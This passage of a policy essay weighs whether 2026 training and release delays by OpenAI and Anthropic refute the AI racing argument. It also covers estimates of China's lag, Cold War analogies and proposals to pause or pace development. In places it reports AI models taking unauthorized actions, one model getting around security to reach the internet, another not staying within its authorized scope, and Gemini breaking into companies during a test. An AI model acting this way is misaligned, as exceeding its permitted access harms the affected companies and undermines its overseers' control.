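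Amodei also changed his mind that year about slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. Yet Anthropic adopted only one part of his plan on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He wants developers to coordinate on slowing down so that they can have more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

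The views of people inside these companies also suggest that developers have not lacked fear of the risk. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought that no developer had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

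If competition is what stops a company from being careful, it should welcome rules that bind its rivals too. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who wrote that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Williams and Freund make a milder criticism of Anthropic, saying that it has pushed less hard for regulation than its own argument requires. A company can honestly object to a particular bill, but if it opposes every binding rule that comes close to passing, competition is probably not the main reason it broke its promises.

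## Developers that slowed down alone in 2026

According to the racing argument, faster rivals will overtake a careful developer that doesn't lower its standards to compete. There was little evidence on this before 2026, because the leading developers seldom held back for long after ChatGPT's release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training and kept models off the market, although no common rule required other developers to do the same.

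*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition from employees of frontier developers, said that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where a developer may race only because it doubts that its rivals want to slow down, but signing the petition didn't itself slow any developer's work.

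In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to the news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every rival joined.

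Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump disagreed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, Zuckerberg said companies should police themselves without forming a cartel, and Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins". Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC.

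### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos-class models | Its cyber safeguards weren't strong enough |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training and new product features | Its models had taken unauthorized actions |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities |
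| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had got around security to reach the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | It needed to get better at detecting misuse |
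| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | People need time to study a model before it helps build the next one |

The longest delay was for Mythos. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, but until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei described the delay in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and thought it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

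Caution probably delayed the release by less than four months, because a developer always needs some time between finishing a model and selling it. OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4. The delay also didn't completely prevent unauthorized access, since one group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

In the summer, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

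In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns about that model. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned.

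Anthropic's delay in November affected pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of data. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. That was around 2% of the about 5,300 employees it had at the end of September, though it must have been a larger share of its researchers.

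### How much does a 14-day wait cost?

Anthropic's 14-day rule is the only item in the table that directly limits how a developer uses AI to build more AI. A company that withholds a model from release can still use it to build the next one, so withholding it may cost revenue without slowing development.

Under the rule, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, and safety work is exempt. During the wait, the company therefore loses only the extra speed the new model would have given its capability research. If the new model made that research 20% faster than it was with the previous one, a 14-day wait would set the company back by less than two and a half days. If it doubled the speed, the setback would be a week.

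The rule is a small sacrifice now, but it would become a larger one as recursive self-improvement sped up, which is when a company would be most tempted to drop it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### Restraint or necessary repairs?

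A delay is evidence against the racing argument only if the developer could have gained by going ahead. Some of these delays look more like ordinary product fixes. Customers want an AI agent to stay within its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it did not care about catastrophic risk.

Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Better security may protect the public from criminals and hostile states, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. The company's interests and the public's overlap much less when it comes to fixing alignment flaws that customers would never notice.

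The Mythos delay is the best example of a company giving up something valuable. Customers wanted the models because they were good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but the same ability made them dangerous to others. Strict safeguards can also reduce sales after a release. Amodei said rivals sometimes used the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win over customers.

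Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that outsiders don't see. What we can infer about competition from the delays depends on whether Anthropic was forced into them. A developer that has to stop because it can't control its models will stop even in a fierce race, so its stopping is weak evidence of whether it would freely make a choice that hurt it.

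### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models after disclosing on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Between mid-October and 18 November, it released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family. According to Freedom Bunker, Google said the last one, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In Gan's model, when only one developer is careful, its rivals slow down slightly. Google's release dates show no sign of this, though Google might have released models sooner if no rival had slowed down.

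Chinese developers kept going too. On 4 November, two months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of Astra on one index. In October Anthropic said that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. If so, the months in which only selected partners could use Mythos gave defenders a short head start.

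OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back at the same time, so neither was really slowing down alone. If two evenly matched companies both lose a few weeks, their relative positions hardly change, so comparing them can't show what happens to a developer that slows down while every rival speeds ahead. Google is a better comparison, but it had been behind the other two in some respects, and its autumn releases may only reflect when its models were ready.

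The two companies may also have slowed because they felt less threatened. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) excerpts Amodei's November essay. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley guessed that American companies worried less about China catching up because they had made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on their outputs. Kimi's score doesn't fit that guess very well, but the reasoning matches the 2013 race model, in which a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful.

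### Did the slower companies lose business?

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion. He called this disappointing because the company had been growing faster and had struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI. He attributed the result mostly to products, citing customers' dislike of several Claude models, the impressive GPT-6 Astra, and problems with how Anthropic's Fable models retained data.

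The timing doesn't suggest that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic's growth much. The company was growing faster while it kept Mythos from the public, and its growth slowed after it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Releasing Mythos earlier might have brought in more revenue. It might also have given customers a reason to stay during the summer, so withholding it may have had a delayed effect.

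Anthropic lost ground for a while. Mowshowitz described a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals' in usefulness, but by late October he thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. In November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was first or joint first on the Artificial Analysis index. So at least one restrained developer fell behind and recovered within months. This counts against the idea that a developer can't regain a lost position, though Anthropic kept developing its models in the meantime.

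OpenAI's pauses had no obvious effect on its business either. In November Parekh still put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have left OpenAI less time to polish GPT-6.2 Astra, which got mostly negative reactions, but nobody has shown a connection.

### A warning to investors

In the prospectus for its public share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to guard against theft of its model weights. It warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

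The warning in the prospectus is weaker evidence of real losses than it may seem. The prospectus had about 94 pages of risk factors, and companies list every danger they can think of because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning also gave no estimate of how much revenue or progress the company would lose by pausing.

As Mowshowitz reads other parts of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other developers didn't, but would pace its development further only if the whole industry did. The delay and the 14-day rule go slightly beyond that.

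Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and began trading on 19 November, in the largest stock market listing on record. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and settled at around $1.3 trillion by about the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The essay isn't the reason for that drop, since the shares rose on the day Amodei published it. AI shares in general were also falling around then.

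On that day, 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Some of the rise may have come from index funds rather than from investors rewarding caution. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Tech Trenches, a blog that doubts Anthropic's motives, notes that the shares were up about 7% in the morning. More than half of the gain therefore came later, which fits buying by index funds but doesn't prove it.

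The price rise would be hard to interpret even without MSCI. Investors had known about the pretraining delay for five weeks, so the share price should already have reflected its cost. On 30 November they mainly learned that some releases were on hold, that staff were moving to safety work and that Anthropic had adopted the 14-day rule. The successful listing is better evidence that investors will tolerate some delay, because they had read about it before they bought shares.

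### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches points out that people outside Anthropic never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suggested that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint".

Tech Trenches doesn't go that far. Its author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but the prospectus can't show how much the postponement slowed Anthropic down. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later stages of training, as part of a normal cycle. If the computers were busy with other useful work, a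 six-week delay could set the company back by far less than six weeks. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose an outright fake, which is plausible, though an employee might not see a convenient schedule as a fake.

Anthropic also changed its stated reason for the delay. In October it mentioned protecting the weights from theft, and in November it added alignment. The company may have found a second use for the time, or it may have wanted the delay to sound more public-spirited after the listing.

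Sceptics also say that the delay didn't affect anything Anthropic was selling. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading, although Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. The hold on general releases does affect products. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but he isn't a neutral judge of how much his company has sacrificed.

Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with its product launches and fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence, because when four companies release 44 major models in less than a year, almost any announcement will fall close to a launch.

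Outside evaluators could resolve some of these doubts. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, but its review ended before the pretraining run would have started. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. These evaluators could check when pretraining starts and which jobs use a new model during its first 14 days. But according to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day period or publish a record of it.

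### Was Anthropic going slower at all?

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speedup. The size of the speedup is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, a six-week delay that stopped all progress would still leave it improving them about 1.8 times as fast over a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because delaying one pretraining run doesn't stop other work. So the company may have given up some of its lead, but it didn't slow capability growth to the rate of a year earlier.

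Six weeks is also short compared with the time Amodei says safety needs. It is about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he asked for in September. It is a much larger share of his company's lead, because he says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, so a delay too short to solve a hard research problem can still be long enough to worry shareholders.

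### What a few months can test

In 2026, Anthropic held back a powerful model for months and remained near the top. OpenAI cancelled a release and put out a replacement before winter. These events are evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which any developer that hesitates is quickly and permanently overtaken.

Anthropic's revenue and rankings in November couldn't yet show the effect of delaying pretraining, because every model it was selling then came from an earlier run. Anthropic says in its prospectus that frontier training can take weeks or months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), and further training and testing come after pretraining. A run that starts in January probably won't produce a model for customers before spring 2027.

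Anthropic also had enough money to wait. Its commitments to buy computing power are enormous, but it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, roughly two years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Shareholders can't easily force it to hurry, because a special share gives the founders as a group 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and employees can leave. A developer with less money, or with owners who could replace its management, might not survive the same choices.

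Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. If a rival has released a clearly better model by then, an extension would be more informative than the original six weeks, because Anthropic could lose customers by waiting longer.

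## The rival outside any agreement

A rule that bound every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to carry on. People who oppose a slowdown often say that China will race whatever anyone else does, so American restraint would only change who wins. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a more general fatalism in the industry, the belief that if a technology can be invented, somebody will eventually invent it.

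Restraint is pointless only if the rival is determined to race and can keep up its speed after the leader slows down. Governments have misjudged rivals before, both by fearing a race that wasn't happening and by trusting a promise that the other side was breaking.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission months earlier and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany.

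In 1942, the year the US Army took charge of the American effort, the German army concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German physicists spent the following years on small reactors that never sustained a chain reaction. The Americans didn't know this. British intelligence judged by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He got it in November 1944, when a team following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

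The Manhattan Project was started because of Germany, but the people running it later had other reasons to finish it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because Germany had no bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because the bomb might save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few because leaving might hurt their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that its staff never worked harder to speed up the work than after Germany surrendered.

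Spies at Los Alamos helped to create the next rival by passing the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy.

### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues used the missile gap to show how wrong beliefs about a rival can speed up a race. In this case the Soviet Union encouraged the mistake. After it launched Sputnik in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so large, expensive and slow to prepare that the military deployed only a handful.

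In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. American spy planes found almost no missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the country, and President Eisenhower couldn't answer his critics without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and won.

Satellite photographs lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961, still more than the 4 that existed. The Kennedy administration knew by then that the gap was in America's favour, yet it still planned a force of about a thousand missiles. The Soviet Union was then far behind, but it had about 1,500 by the early 1970s. Its leaders might have built many of them even without the American build-up. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would have built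 a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that each side's build-up had set off a reaction from the other.

### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then sponsored a convention banning such weapons, which countries began to sign in April 1972. It did not require routine inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug business. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

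In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviet Union comes close to the rival that supporters of racing describe, since neither American restraint nor a treaty stopped its biological weapons program. But some of its scientists thought they were in a race too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had secretly continued their own program. Inspections might have corrected that belief and also exposed the Soviet cheating.

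The deception did little military harm to the United States, because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack and could tolerate being wrong about biological ones. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive could not tolerate cheating so easily.

Better intelligence would probably have helped most in the biological weapons case. In the other two, the United States learned the truth and kept building. These mistakes are a reason to check what a rival is doing before accepting that nothing will stop it, though three famous cases can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals.

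### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on what they measure. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. The article adds about two months to that estimate because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

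The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, starts from computing power instead. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

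| Basis of the estimate | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| Public release dates (Epoch) | About 7 months |
| Release dates, allowing for unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months |
| Computing power, without distillation (IFP) | About 13 months |
| Computing power, with distillation (IFP) | About 6.5 months |

The rough agreement between the first and last rows is only weakly reassuring, because IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps and its answer also depends on the 16-to-1 ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about 9 to 1 between the two countries, but only about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart. Sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's trend each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. A ratio of 3.5 would then give a lead of about six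 months from computing power alone, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain.

An average also hides differences between skills. ChinaTalk finds China closest in coding by AI agents, which matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's near-tie with GPT-6 Astra on one index may therefore reflect what that index tests more than the overall gap.

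### A follower that needs a leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. Besides distilling American models, they can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after it first goes on sale. Spies can steal what nobody publishes. In February Anthropic reported about 16 million suspicious exchanges with its models by Chinese companies, 13 million of them from the developer MiniMax. In September it reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million. (Anthropic is also a prominent supporter of tighter export controls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to copying.)

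If this is right, a Chinese developer that wanted to race at full speed would still slow down when the Americans did. If American companies kept each new model private for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the lead more, but not eliminate it. On IFP's trend, halving the computing power used for research would eventually set developers back about three months.

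But holding models back protects the lead only if those models are secure. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight by stealing a model or its methods, and doubts that American companies are on track to keep out a determined state.

Two ways of protecting the lead also work against each other. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. If such defences last, the gap should widen. But if China can't copy American models, its progress will depend on its own work, so an American slowdown would no longer do much to slow it.

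### Is China racing?

Chinese AI spending doesn't look like a crash programme. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of that difference reflects export controls and a shortage of capital rather than a lack of ambition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

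Chinese companies have also ordered few of the best American chips they can legally buy, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably take every chip it could get, though it might also refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which must have strengthened any fear of being cut off.

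All this fits a country that wants to stay close behind and become self-sufficient better than one that has staked everything on being first. But it is weak evidence about China's future plans, and Biopreparat also looked harmless from outside.

### What each government refused

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he called AI almost entirely positive, said its few bad aspects needed care, and rejected any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

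TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the same calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". The state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

This reaction is a poor test of whether China would accept a mutual slowdown, because Amodei hadn't offered one on equal terms. He wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world, and he planned to seek China's cooperation while "holding the line on export controls". A government that wanted to slow AI down could still refuse terms that would keep it in second place. American officials also had reason to reject a slowdown by American companies alone, so neither refusal rules out a deal that binds both sides.

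### What they agreed

The Chinese and American governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

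Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Taiwanese news site UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

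None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. A warning channel helps after something has gone wrong, and shared testing methods could help both sides recognise a dangerous model, but a government can adopt both and keep racing. The talks are also part of the negotiations over tariffs and chips. They therefore have regular meetings and senior leaders, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, but a trade dispute could stop them.

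### Talk that starts a race

Some researchers think that calling AI development a race helps make it one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race and of someone winning it. They argued that the talk alone could make each side feel insecure, discourage cooperation and persuade governments that they had no time for safety.

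The mechanism is easiest to see in a stag hunt. In the earlier worked example, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will be careful too. Speeches that lowered its confidence from 90% to 80% would make it hurry. Its rival would see this and correctly conclude that it should hurry too. The missile gap worked somewhat like this. A Soviet boast prompted American missiles, which then prompted Soviet ones.

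Companies can also profit from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based partly on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how technology companies have used the Chinese threat in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings to argue for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. The companies don't all want the same policies, since some want to sell chips to China and others want those sales stopped.

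A story can be self-serving and still be true, though. China might race because of American chip restrictions, or because AI is useful, even if no American ever used the word "race". If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, kinder language would change very little. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh identified a plausible danger but didn't measure how much talk changes what governments do, which is hard to do when speeches and spending rise together.

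Defining "leading" would make the talk more useful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities count, how large a lead would matter and for how long, and how a slightly better model would defeat a country with more factories or stronger alliances.

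### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wants to use some of the American lead to work on safety. He thinks democratic countries could coordinate to gain the extra year or two he asked for in September without giving up the lead.

American developers can delay their work by only as much as their lead before China catches up. Slowing down more gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. Suppose China is seven months behind and keeps its present speed. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in seven months. If they continue at half speed, China takes 14 months to catch up, but the American developers make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they have still delayed their work by only seven months.

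With a nine-month lead, the United States could delay for a total of nine months before China caught up. IFP's estimate suggests about 13 months if the United States could stop all distillation. So even on an optimistic estimate, the United States would have to use up nearly its whole lead to get the shorter of the delays Amodei mentions, and it would end up level with China. It could get more time only if its slowdown also slowed China.

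Lifland's main objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is based on this mismatch. The AI Futures Project, where he works, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The group also modelled Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest the United States could adopt the rule without losing its lead, and that the rule alone would provide much less time than Amodei says is valuable.

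Amodei also hopes for agreements with China and ranks them by difficulty. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, the easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a general slowdown or pause would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage.

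The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites could count missiles, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The column also points out that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that expects the leader to pause may race to catch up. According to the column, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe rather than when it runs short of chips.

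### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project would address China from the start. Lifland wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while looking for ways to slow China down.

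This plan allows for an unstoppable rival without assuming that one exists. China's response would also reveal more than speeches can, because it would be a response to a real sacrifice. But Nixon's decision in 1969 shows the risk of such a step. It helped produce a treaty, but the Soviet Union broke it, and Soviet scientists didn't believe that the Americans had stopped.

The biggest difficulty comes from Lifland's premise. If the lead is too short to give safety the time it needs, it may also be too short to last through the negotiations. The first Soviet–American talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years to produce an agreement. If China were seven months behind, it would have good reason to keep the Americans talking while its developers caught up. The United States could set a deadline, but then China could just wait to find out whether the pause was real. Copying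 reduces this risk somewhat, since a paused leader provides nothing new to copy, though China could still study the models it already had.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that a slowdown coordinated across companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" given the current state of the world. Trump's statements at Shenzhen support her view, at least for his presidency.

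### Would winning help?

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the usual motive for racing, the belief that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China used similar reasoning to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the belief is true, racing defeats its own purpose.

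A government that expected its rival to gain such an advantage would see the rival's project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before the project was finished. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. Even if a country won safely, whoever commanded the system might become too powerful for its courts, elections or armed forces to restrain, so a democracy could lose the freedoms it had raced to protect.

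*Triple Risk* adds a reason to fear war. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, but AI is hard to measure, so two countries could each enter a crisis believing that they would win. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, arriving second would be less disastrous, which weakens both the case for racing and the claim that a rival would start a war to avoid arriving second.

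Katzke and Futerman make a better case for a joint halt than for stopping alone. If the United States halted and China kept going, there could still be a war, a loss of control or an extreme concentration of power in Beijing. Both governments would also have to accept their argument. A leader who thinks AI is almost entirely positive won't see the race as a trap, and will see a rival's caution as an opportunity.

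### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a remedy that doesn't require trust. It argues that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that states make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and that they build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

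If the threat worked, a determined rival would gain nothing by ignoring an agreement, because it could never finish the race. The threat would also restrain the leader, which might reassure whoever was behind. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it wouldn't depend on anybody's promise.

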